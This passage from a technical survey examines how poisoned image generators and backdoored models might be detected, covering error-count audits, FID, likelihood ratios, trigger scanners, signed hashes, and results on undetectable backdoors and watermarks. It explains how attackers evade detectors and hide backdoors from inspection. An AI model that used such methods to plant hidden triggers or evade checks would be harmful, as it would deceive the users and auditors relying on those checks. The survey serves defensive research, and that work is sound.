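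All these figures come from the classifier that the attack targeted. An auditor with a different classifier would probably see smaller falls.

### How many digits reveal light poisoning

The digit generators are easier to audit because the classifier rarely misreads clean digits. It misreads 0.5% of digits from a clean generator and 16.8% from a generator with 20% poisoning. An auditor who draws 27 digits and raises an alarm at two or more misreadings would detect the poisoned generator about 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

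For lighter poisoning, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the misreading rates of the clean and the poisoned generator. A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power needs approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

digits if the auditor knows $p_0$. For the rise from 0.5% to about 1.4% expected at 1% poisoning, $n$ is roughly 1,100. The clean generator would produce five or six misread digits in a set of that size, and the poisoned one about 16.

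The 1.4% is an extrapolation, and the calculation assumes a baseline that nobody has measured precisely. If the 0.5% that Beerens and colleagues report comes from 1,000 digits, like their other rates, it represents five errors, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.2%. An auditor who had to estimate the baseline from an equal number of clean digits would need about 2,400 digits from each generator.

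Real handwritten digits are a poor substitute for the clean generator. The classifier misreads 0.98% of MNIST's test digits, nearly double its rate on clean generated ones. By the same extrapolation, it would misread about 0.97% of the digits from a generator with 0.5% poisoning, so that generator would look no worse than MNIST.

### Changes in the pictures themselves

An auditor can also compare the pictures directly, without using the classifier's answers. Beerens and Higham measured the distance between pictures that the clean and tampered generators drew from the same noise. They also computed the Fréchet distance (FID) between the two sets. For feature means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, it is

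$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A shift or a change of spread will therefore raise it.

The table compares each class's results when the attack targeted that class with the range of its results when the attack targeted one of the other nine.

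| Pictures of | FID, this class attacked | FID, another class attacked | Same-noise distance, this class attacked | Same-noise distance, another class attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 90 | 30–48 | 0.036 | 0.002–0.009 |
| English springer | 104 | 37–52 | 0.035 | 0.003–0.008 |
| Cassette player | 76 | 47–58 | 0.046 | 0.019–0.033 |
| Chain saw | 125 | 83–96 | 0.074 | 0.014–0.021 |
| Church | 50 | 24–36 | 0.034 | 0.005–0.015 |
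| French horn | 70 | 45–53 | 0.27 | 0.039–0.072 |
| Garbage truck | 68 | 42–55 | 0.062 | 0.011–0.021 |
| Gas pump | 75 | 49–65 | 0.085 | 0.016–0.052 |
| Golf ball | 105 | 38–61 | 0.049 | 0.004–0.010 |
| Parachute | 54 | 29–39 | 0.084 | 0.017–0.040 |

Each class scores highest on both measures in the generator where it is the target. An auditor with only one suspect generator can't use this pattern, because one set of ten results doesn't show what is normal for each class. In six of the ten tampered generators, chain saws had a higher FID than the attacked class, and in five, pictures of French horns changed more than those of the attacked class.

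The auditor therefore needs to know how much each class usually changes. A rough check is to divide each same-noise distance by the median for that class across the nine generators that targeted something else. The attacked class then has the highest ratio in all ten generators, at 1.9 to 7.2 times its usual distance, while no other class exceeds 2.2 times. An auditor would have to get a similar baseline by fine-tuning the clean generator several times in harmless ways. Beerens and Higham had no harmlessly fine-tuned generator, so we don't know whether ordinary fine-tuning on pictures of fish would make tench stand out just as much.

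A large change in the pictures doesn't mean that they fool the classifier. The attack on French horns changed its pictures more than any other attack, but lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two points. The attack on tench changed its pictures less than a seventh as much, yet cut accuracy to 3%.

The FID results need particular caution because estimates from small sets are biased upwards, and 100 pictures are very few for the large feature vectors that FID normally uses. The features also come from an Inception network, the design that the attack targeted, and another network might show a smaller difference. Beerens and Higham conclude that FID does not increase significantly for the other classes, but they publish no baseline, such as the FID between two sets that the untouched generator made from different starting noise.

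In the digit experiment, Beerens and colleagues calculated the Fréchet distance from MNIST for each digit and averaged the ten results. This distance rose at every step from 0% to 100% poisoning, and the fully poisoned generator was about as far from MNIST as the perturbed training images were. They kept the sets the same size because the bias in this distance depends on set size. However, they calculated the distance from 128 features of the target classifier, which can't change its label for a picture unless those features change. The distance therefore partly measures misreadings, though it can rise without the classifier getting any digit wrong.

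### The pattern of wrong answers

The classifier's errors may also reveal how the attacker made the poison. For each requested digit, Beerens and colleagues recorded how often the classifier gave each of the ten labels to the perturbed training images and to the fully poisoned generator's images, then calculated the correlation between the two lists. It ranged from 0.79 for 3s to 0.98 for 5s. The generator learned only from the correct labels, but its digits tended to produce the same wrong labels as the original attack.

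A defender who has the target classifier could perturb some clean digits and compare the resulting wrong answers with those for the suspect generator. This would be most useful after an audit has found too many misreadings, to help decide whether the cause is an attack or poor drawing. But a high correlation is weak evidence without the same comparison for a clean generator. The correlation uses only ten numbers from each set of wrong answers, so one common wrong answer shared by both sets can be enough to make it high. For example, the classifier might often mistake a badly drawn 4 for a 9, and a perturbation might also make it read a 4 as a 9. The clean generator produced too few errors to check whether its mistakes follow the same pattern, so the comparison would need thousands of digits from that generator or a deliberately undertrained clean one.

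### The likelihood ratio

A count of misreadings uses only one fact about each picture. If the defender knew the probability of every picture under both generators, there would be a best possible test. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of picture $x$ under the clean generator and $q(x)$ its probability under the suspect one. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that flags the pictures with the largest ratios $q(x)/p(x)$ has a true positive rate at least as high as any other test with the same false positive rate. A true positive here is a picture from the suspect generator that the test flags. Flagging a picture $x$ adds $p(x)$ to the false positive rate and $q(x)$ to the true positive rate, so when the false positive rate is limited, it makes sense to flag the pictures with the most $q(x)$ per unit of $p(x)$.

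For a batch of independent images, the defender multiplies the likelihood ratios, or adds their logarithms. If the defender knows only whether the classifier got each image wrong, the product depends only on the number of errors, so counting them is the best test available. A test that uses the full images could do better.

How much better depends on how different the poisoned pictures are. Suppose, as before, that a share $\pi$ of the suspect's pictures comes from an adversarial distribution $a$ and the rest from $p$. Then

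$$\Lambda(x) = 1-\pi+\pi\,\frac{a(x)}{p(x)} .$$

With 1% poisoning, the ratio never falls below 0.99, so a harmless-looking digit is only very slight evidence that the generator is clean. A digit that is far more probable under $a$ than under $p$ can be strong evidence of poisoning.

In the best case for the defender, the clean generator never produces anything like an adversarial digit, and finding one settles the matter. But a batch of $n$ digits contains no adversarial ones with probability $(1-\pi)^n$, and in that case it looks exactly like a clean batch. For a false alarm rate $\alpha$, the detection rate of any test on the pictures is therefore at most

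$$1-(1-\alpha)(1-\pi)^n .$$

Detecting 1% poisoning 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, takes at least 293 digits. This holds for any score, provided the generator's output is a mixture of 1% poisoned and 99% clean digits. Counting misreadings took about 1,100 digits, so the best possible test would need at least about a quarter as many.

Diffusion models don't output these probabilities, but a defender with both sets of weights could estimate them. For example, the defender could add the same noise to a picture, have each network estimate that noise, and sum the differences between their squared errors over many noise levels, with suitable weights. If the suspect network estimates the noise more accurately, the picture is probably more likely under the suspect generator than under the clean one. Neither poisoning paper tried this.

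The likelihood ratio is the best test of which of two generators made a picture, but it doesn't test whether the picture fools a classifier. Like the batch tests, it would also respond to harmless fine-tuning. It would be most useful to a moderator who has a copy of a generator known to be poisoned and wants to recognise its pictures among uploads.

### Checking a model behind a service

*PromptLA* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for customers of a service that provides only pictures. The test compares pictures that the original and suspect generators produce from the same prompt. It extracts features from the pictures with Inception-v3, fits a Gaussian to each set, and estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians, which is the average logarithm of their likelihood ratio.

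Two sets from the same generator also differ a little, so Zhang and colleagues compare the divergence with that ordinary variation:

$$\beta = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P')} - 1 .$$

Here $P$ and $P'$ are estimates from two separate sets of images from the original generator, and $Q$ is an estimate from the suspect's images. If the suspect is unaltered, $\beta$ should be close to zero.

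Some prompts reveal an alteration much better than others, so PromptLA tests prompts from a library five at a time. In each round, it generates more pictures for the remaining prompts and drops any that are significantly less revealing than the best one. If $\beta$ for the best prompt reaches a threshold, PromptLA reports tampering. Otherwise, it tests the next five. PromptLA's average AUC was about 0.97 across 13 alterations of four text-to-image models, including fine-tuning, random changes to the weights and replacement with an older version.

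False alarms are a weakness of PromptLA. With its two recommended settings, it reported tampering in 2 of 20 tests (10%) and 5 of 20 tests (25%) on an unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.5. A library of 50 prompts gives an unaltered model ten chances to exceed the threshold, one per group, so a false alarm rate of only 1% per group would add up to about 10%. Checking an unaltered model also took an average of 1,645 or 1,410 pictures, depending on the setting, or around two hours at the reported five seconds per picture.

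It is unclear whether PromptLA would detect CRAFTed-Diffusion. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the weights, PromptLA's AUC was about 0.7 for a total change of 110 in Euclidean distance and 1.0 for a change of 386. Beerens and Higham limited the total change to 0.05. If the two papers measure distance in the same way, that is over 2,000 times smaller than the change that gave an AUC of 0.7. But Beerens and Higham chose their change to affect the classifier, so it does far more than a random change of the same size would. PromptLA uses Inception-v3 features, which should help it detect an attack on that network if the prompt library includes the attacked class, but a list of general prompts might omit a class such as tench.

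Other methods check whether a service runs the model it claims to run, using prompts on which that model behaves unusually. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, 2026) uses prompts near the boundary between two concepts. For such a prompt, the claimed model might sometimes draw a corgi and sometimes a bagel, while other models always draw the same thing. *VerifyPrompt* (2024) reports that its prompts can also distinguish a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion v2.1 from the original. These methods would treat a harmless update the same way as an attack.

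### Scanners that look for an input trigger

Most scanners for tampered diffusion models were designed for a different attack, in which the attacker blends a trigger into the starting noise. With $g$ for the trigger, $x_T$ for ordinary noise and $\gamma$ for a weight, the altered noise is

$$x_T^{b} = g + \gamma\, x_T .$$

The attacker trains the generator to turn this noise into a chosen picture, such as Hello Kitty, and to produce normal pictures from ordinary noise.

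In *DisDet*, Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024) measure how far the noise's histogram is from that of Gaussian noise, and flag the noise if the difference is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean noise. This caught every trigger from the earlier attacks they tested. They then designed a trigger that barely changes the histogram, and nearly all the noise altered with it passed.

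*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes an input slightly several times and measures how similar the resulting pictures are. Small changes to ordinary noise lead to different pictures, whereas an input containing a trigger keeps producing the trigger's target. For text prompts, the method appends random phrases instead of adding noise. The average AUC was nearly 1 for generators without prompts and 0.9 for those with prompts or other conditions.

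These two methods judge a supplied input, whereas *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the generator's weights to search for the trigger. It adjusts a pattern to make the generator's outputs as similar as possible and flags the generator if the pattern makes enough of them nearly identical. Clean generators have such patterns too, but these usually lead to plain or random-looking pictures, so the method penalises outputs whose pixel values vary very little or very much. In tests on 177 clean and 196 tampered generators, it was close to 100% accurate. Without the penalty, accuracy fell to between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack.

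Trigger searches can fail even on the attacks they were made for. Truong and Le (2025) found in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that two earlier searches, Elijah and TERD, did poorly when triggers were complex or poisoning rates were low.

The poisoned digit generator and CRAFTed-Diffusion both start from ordinary Gaussian noise, so DisDet should not flag it. Small changes to the input should lead to different digits or tench, as with a clean generator, so UFID has no unusual similarity to detect. The attacker hasn't planted a pattern that makes all the outputs alike, so Diff-Cleanse has nothing to recover. A negative result from these scanners is therefore no evidence that the generator's pictures are safe for a classifier.

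A newer scanner, described in *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limitation. It records the network's noise estimates during denoising and measures how much they change from one step to the next. Prompts with a trigger caused unusually large changes at certain steps, compared with a baseline from 500 clean samples supplied by the service provider. With a poisoned digit generator, ordinary requests would already produce the effect, so the baseline would include it. For CRAFTed-Diffusion, one could treat the word "tench" as a trigger, but the attack changes fine details rather than replacing the whole picture, so any disturbance might be much smaller. The test would be fairer if the baseline came from the untampered original generator.

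### Hashes, signed weights and planted signatures

If a user has both files, the most reliable way to check a published model for tampering is to compare the files' hashes, which doesn't require generating any pictures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. CRAFTed-Diffusion has to change the weights, so its file's hash won't match the original's, however similar the pictures are.

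A different hash doesn't prove poisoning, though. Converting the weights to another file format or a lower numerical precision also changes the hash. So does reordering a network's internal units, even though the network still computes the same thing, which is why Zhang and colleagues specify that a comparison of weights should first remove such differences. If the hashes still differ, the user knows the models differ but not why.

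To check a file against its hash, users need the correct hash from a trustworthy source. A publisher can sign the hash with a private key, and users can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. This protects users if somebody replaces the file on a hosting site, but not if an attacker publishes a poisoned generator under their own name and signs it.

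A publisher can also plant a signature in the pictures. In *Securing Deep Generative Models with Universal Adversarial Signature*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) train one network to make tiny changes to images and another to detect those changes. They then fine-tune a generator on the changed images so that its pictures carry the signature, which can include a code identifying the generator. The second network recognised 99.9% to 100% of images that the first had signed directly, but this doesn't measure how well it recognises the generator's own pictures.

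The process is much like poisoning a generator with perturbed training images. Zeng and colleagues report that generators, including a diffusion model that works on compressed images, could learn the signature at 256 × 256 pixels. This makes it more plausible that the digit attack could work on photographs, although their signature was designed to be easy for a network to recognise.

A planted signature can show where images came from, but it is a poor test for tampering. Publishers want it to survive changes to the generator, so a copy with slightly altered weights may well keep it. Beerens and Higham's small adjustment could leave such a signature intact while making the classifier misclassify images of tench. A signature that disappeared after any fine-tuning would not distinguish tampering from harmless changes.

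None of these checks can show that the publisher's training data was clean. If a publisher unknowingly trains a generator on perturbed images, the genuine file is itself poisoned. Its hash is correct, its cryptographic signature is valid, and its pictures carry the right planted signature. If a defender uses another copy as the clean reference, the comparisons will show no difference because both copies have the same fault. The defender would need a generator trained on different data, and would then have to separate the effects of poisoning from the ordinary differences between the two generators.

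## Why no single signature can cover every poisoned generator

Every check so far misses some poisoned generators, and most need something the defender may lack, such as the target classifier or a clean reference. A short construction shows that a score computed from the image alone could catch every case only if it could detect the classifier's mistakes. The construction is an illustration, and no one is known to have carried out such an attack.

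### A generator that repeats natural errors

Take one requested label $y$, say the digit 4. A clean generator draws images for this label with density $p(x)$, and we assume that every one of them truly shows a 4. The classifier $f$ misreads a share $e$ of them. An attacker now builds a generator that draws only the misread images, in the same proportions as before:

$$q(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/e & \text{if } f(x) \neq y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

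Dividing by $e$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every image from this generator shows a 4, fools the classifier, and reaches the user because somebody arranged it, so all of them are adversarial images. But the clean generator's misread images also follow exactly the distribution $q$, so nothing in a misread 4 indicates which generator produced it, and any score has an AUC of 0.5 for separating the two generators' misread images.

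If a detector flags a share $t$ of the poisoned generator's images, it must also flag a share $t$ of the clean generator's images that $f$ misclassifies. These make up a share $e$ of the clean output, so the detector's false positive rate is at least $e\,t$. The rate equals $e\,t$ only if the detector never flags a clean image that $f$ classifies correctly. The best detector flags exactly the images that $f$ misclassifies. This is trivial for a defender who has $f$ and the requested label. Without the label, the detector must correctly identify what an image shows even where $f$ fails, so it could be used to build a better classifier than $f$.

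An attacker could approximate this generator by drawing images from a clean generator and keeping those that $f$ misclassifies. Beerens and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.5% on clean generated digits, so each error would take about 200 draws. Collecting 51,918 errors, the number of digits in their poisoned training set, would take about 10 million draws. That is feasible for small digit images, though a diffusion model trained on the collection would only approximate $q$.

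The attacker can also mix these errors with ordinary output. If a share $m$ comes from $q$ and the rest from $p$, we can measure the difference from the clean generator by the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of images, so it limits how far a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate. It equals 1 minus the overlap of the two densities. Where $f$ errs, $p$ is the smaller density, and elsewhere $q$ is zero, so $p$ and $q$ overlap by $e$. This gives

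$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = 1-e, \qquad \mathrm{TV}\big(p,\ (1-m)p + m q\big) = m(1-e).$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $e = 0.03$, the distance is 0.097. The classifier misreads 12.7% of the mixed output and 3% of the clean output, so a detector that flags exactly the misread images achieves the full difference of 9.7 points. Even when the defender knows that a misread image came from the mixed generator, the probability that it came from the poisoned part is only

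$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)\,e} = \frac{0.1}{0.127} \approx 0.79 .$$

About one misread image in five is therefore an ordinary error, and no closer study of the picture can tell which.

The generator is much easier to catch with a batch of images. An auditor who has the classifier and the labels, and knows the usual 3% error rate, needs about 73 images to detect the rise to 12.7% with a 5% false alarm rate and 95% power. This estimate uses the same formula as the earlier one for lightly poisoned digits.

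### Limits of the construction

The construction rules out a signature that covers every poisoned generator, but not one that works on a particular generator researchers have built. The digit generator, for example, learned from perturbed images, so its output may contain traces that natural errors lack. It might draw a faint grey pattern where a clean generator leaves the background black. In the construction, an image is never more than $1/e$ times as probable under the poisoned generator as under the clean one. Learned perturbations have no such limit, so a score might separate them from natural errors very well.

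The assumption that every image shows a 4 may also fail for some of the misclassified images. A good classifier may misread a 4 because its top is nearly closed, but people might then disagree about whether it is a 4 or a 9, which makes the image ambiguous rather than adversarial. A batch of badly drawn 4s would also look odd to anyone familiar with the clean generator's usual output. The attacker could discard the ambiguous images, but would then need to sample even more.

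### From detecting perturbed images to classifying them

In the construction, a good detector amounts to a better classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a similar connection for perturbed images.

Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. The detector succeeds on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Rejecting $x$ counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. Tramèr proves that if a detector fails on a share $\beta$ of clean images at distance $\epsilon$, one can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and fails on at most a share $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$.

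The new classifier first runs the detector on the suspect image $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

Suppose $\hat x$ is a perturbed copy of $x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away, and the detector succeeds on $x$. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is within range and is accepted. Any accepted image $x'$ that it finds is also at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, so by the triangle inequality $x'$ is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

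The classifier is impractical because it has to search for an accepted image within a given distance, which for a neural network is a hard optimisation problem with no efficient general solution. But the construction needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power, so it would be surprising if a detector could be turned into a far better classifier than anyone has built, even a slow one. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label.

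Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against perturbations of L2 size 1.45, while the best known classifier reached 30%. Another paper reported that its detector withstood changes of L2 size 8.9 to MNIST digits. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8 without exceeding the limit. Tramèr treated results against fixed attacks as worst-case claims, which some of the researchers may not have intended.

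Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier passes this check. On CIFAR-10, their classifier misclassified about 7% of clean images, the detector flagged another 5.55%, and 57.2% of the projected gradient descent attacks went undetected. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, which implies that a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifiers had already reached about 79% at that distance when Tramèr wrote, so the result is plausible. By the reverse theorem, one of those classifiers could be turned into a slow detector with about 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, so the verifier is well short of what a detector could achieve with unlimited computing time.

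The proof relies on an original image, a limit on the distance from it and the triangle inequality. An image generated from noise has no original, and the nearest clean image may be farther away than any distance at which robust classifiers exist. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for less structured attacks, such as adversarial patches that cover part of an image. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it changes, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The theorem therefore doesn't show that images from the digit generator are hard to detect.

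Tramèr's result does apply to a detector meant to work on every poisoned generator. A tampered generator could draw a clean picture internally and perturb it by at most $\epsilon$ before releasing it. A detector that caught the output of all such generators, with few false alarms, would be robust in Tramèr's sense and would imply a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. Anyone claiming to have found a universal signature would therefore also have to make a convincing claim about robust classification.

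### Ten detectors under attack

Experiments from the same period also gave little reason to expect a universal signature. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven papers and found that an attacker who knew the detector could evade every one. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than people had believed even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector.

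Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property distinguishes adversarial images from ordinary ones. Their conclusion covers only the properties that researchers had tried by 2017 and does not prove that no such property exists. All the images in their tests were also perturbed copies of existing ones.

They also found that the most effective detector on MNIST digits was useless on CIFAR-10 photographs, and they advise against evaluating a detector on MNIST alone. A signature is easiest to test on the poisoned digit generator, but success there would be weak evidence that it works on photographs.

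Carlini and Wagner recommended testing detectors with strong attacks and against attackers who know the detector. They also asked researchers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% and to publish their code, which was missing for seven of the ten detectors. Researchers were slow to adopt these recommendations. The 14 detectors in Tramèr's paper date from 2017 to 2021, and the vast majority were not tested against an attacker who took the detector into account. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who attacked each detector directly, follow the recommendations much more closely. They also argue that researchers should check perturbation sizes and report attack success rates, so that a weak attack doesn't make a detector look good.

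Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as $L - \hat L$, where $L$ is the model's average loss under the worst possible perturbations and $\hat L$ is its loss under that attack. A low $\hat L$ can mean that the model is robust or merely that the attack failed to find its weaknesses, so researchers who use only weak attacks can mistake a vulnerable model for a robust one. One ImageNet defence, which removes noise from images before classifying them, was 75% accurate on perturbed images in the original evaluation and 0% accurate under a stronger attack.

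A detector-aware test of a poisoned generator would have to start with the training images. A test that only perturbs finished images would skip the step where the attack is most likely to fail, because the generator may not reproduce what the attacker prepared.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that, if certain mathematical problems are hard, some kinds of tampering are undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can find them. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A test that tried every possible key might still succeed, but it would take impossibly long.

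*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who pays a contractor to train a classifier. The classifier works normally, but the contractor keeps a secret key. With the key, the contractor can change almost any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered classifier treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature, and it changes its answer if the signature is valid. Somebody who can only submit inputs and see the answers can't find the backdoor, because finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute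 but hard to reverse) exist. The construction doesn't hide the code that verifies the signatures, so a customer who inspects the network might notice it.

A second construction withstands inspection of the whole network and its training data. It applies to classifiers of the form

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where the method draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. The contractor draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and therefore flips the answer. Telling the altered $g_i$ from honest ones would solve problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe to be hard. Spectral analysis, which can find poisoned groups in feature space, fails here too.

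The second construction covers simple networks with one layer of random features. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive if those features were trained further, as they are in most modern networks. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

By analogy, inspecting a generator's weights may never be enough to prove that it is clean. An attacker might be able to hide a response to a secret prompt, or to a secret pattern in the starting noise, so well that no efficient scanner could find it. But the result doesn't suggest that a generator could undetectably produce classifier-fooling images in normal use. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, because otherwise the customer would see the errors. They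 also doubt that an attacker could plant such a backdoor by poisoning training data, because spectral methods tend to find this kind of poisoning.

### Watermarks that no efficient test can find

The second result does concern image generators, though it hides a watermark rather than an attack. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024), Gunn, Zhao and Song change only the starting noise, which normally consists of Gaussian numbers with random signs. They keep the sizes of the numbers but take the signs from a pseudorandom code, an idea that Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). Without the key, the code's output looks like a random string of plus and minus signs. The key lists small groups of positions at which the signs multiply to a particular value more often than they would by chance.

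To detect the watermark, the holder of the key runs the diffusion model in reverse to estimate the starting noise, and then checks these groups. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked pictures from ordinary ones, provided the starting noise is indistinguishable from ordinary noise. If such a test existed, anyone could use it to distinguish the noise by running the generator on the noise and testing the resulting pictures. This holds for any number of pictures that an efficient test can process. The guarantee depends on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a hidden rule from sums of bits when some of the answers are wrong.

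The guarantee is much weaker at practical sizes. Most of the experiments used 16,384 noise values and groups of three positions. A simple search through possible groups takes on the order of 268 million steps, and Gunn and colleagues warn against using the scheme where undetectability is critical. Groups of seven would raise this to about $2^{84}$ steps but make the watermark easier to damage. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes faster attacks and reports that detection can take as few as $2^{22}$ operations, or about 4 million. One of these attacks starts from the public part of the key, which somebody hiding a modification would have no reason to publish. Even so, an image classifier that Gunn and colleagues trained to spot the watermark failed, although it quickly learned to spot every other watermark they tried.

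The watermark shows that someone can tamper with a generator without leaving a signature that a defender can compute, even with a clean reference and many pictures. But the watermark does no harm. An efficient classifier can't misclassify watermarked pictures noticeably more often than ordinary ones unless it somehow contains the key. If it did so without the key, counting its errors would be an efficient test for the watermark.

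Suppose an attacker runs a watermarked image service and also supplies a classifier that contains the watermark's key. The classifier gives a wrong label whenever it detects the watermark and otherwise behaves normally, so it would mislabel nearly all the service's pictures. If the parameters are large enough for the proof of undetectability to hold, a customer who has only the pictures could not efficiently distinguish them from those of a clean generator. The example is contrived because the attacker has to supply the classifier, but it rules out a universal signature based on batches of pictures alone, as long as the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard is correct.

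Anyone who has the target classifier and the requested labels can efficiently detect a poisoned generator by counting the classifier's errors on the generator's images, provided the poisoning noticeably raises the error rate. Access to the target classifier therefore plays much the same role as a key in cryptography.

### The case for partial detection

These arguments concern attackers who can do anything mathematically possible, but a defender may only need to detect poisoning that is already known, easy to carry out or careless. Someone who runs the published attack code unchanged isn't trying to evade a signature. A test that catches generators made this way would be useful even if a skilled attacker could get past it. More elaborate attacks also take more computation. An errors-only digit generator, for example, required 10 million draws.

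Theory also suggests that a defender can learn to recognise some kinds of poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that an attacker installs by giving training examples chosen labels or responses. The model has to learn from these examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many examples, correctly marked as containing the trigger or not, can run the same training procedure and recover the rule for detecting the trigger about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not recover.

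The theorem doesn't cover the poisoned digits, because their labels are correct and the attacker puts the information into the images, which the proof excludes. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has marked examples, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice. But a similar argument seems reasonable. If a diffusion model can learn the perturbations from about 50,000 images, another network could probably learn to recognise them from a similar number. The watermark doesn't contradict this, because its designers built it into the sampling procedure, so no generator had to learn it from examples.

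Partial detection is more valuable when the defender has a clean reference and the target classifier, because the attacker must then limit the harm to avoid being caught. For example, if the usual error rate is 3%, an audit of 1,000 images with a 5% false alarm rate would catch the errors-only generator 95% of the time when about 2% of its output came from the poisoned part. To pass reliably, the attacker has to stay well below 2%, which adds fewer than 20 errors per 1,000 images to the usual 30. That may still be enough for some purposes, such as causing errors in a single rare class, so the defender should separately audit the classes that matter most.

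Keeping the test secret can help too, but hiding only its parameters is not enough. Carlini and Wagner also considered an attacker who knows the type of detector but not its parameters, and who can train a similar detector and evade that one instead. For the detector they found hardest to break, 90% of the digits made this way also worked against the original, and 98% did when the attacker allowed somewhat larger changes. A secret test is also harder for others to check for weaknesses, so the defender may think it is more robust than it is.

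Keeping the detection test secret helps more against a published generator than against perturbed uploads. The attacker has to finish the generator before releasing it, while the defender can choose a test afterwards, including one invented after the generator was trained. The operator of a moderation system has less of this advantage, because the attacker learns something about the test from each accepted or rejected upload and can keep adjusting the images until enough of them pass. The operator can slow this down by limiting uploads or changing the test from time to time.
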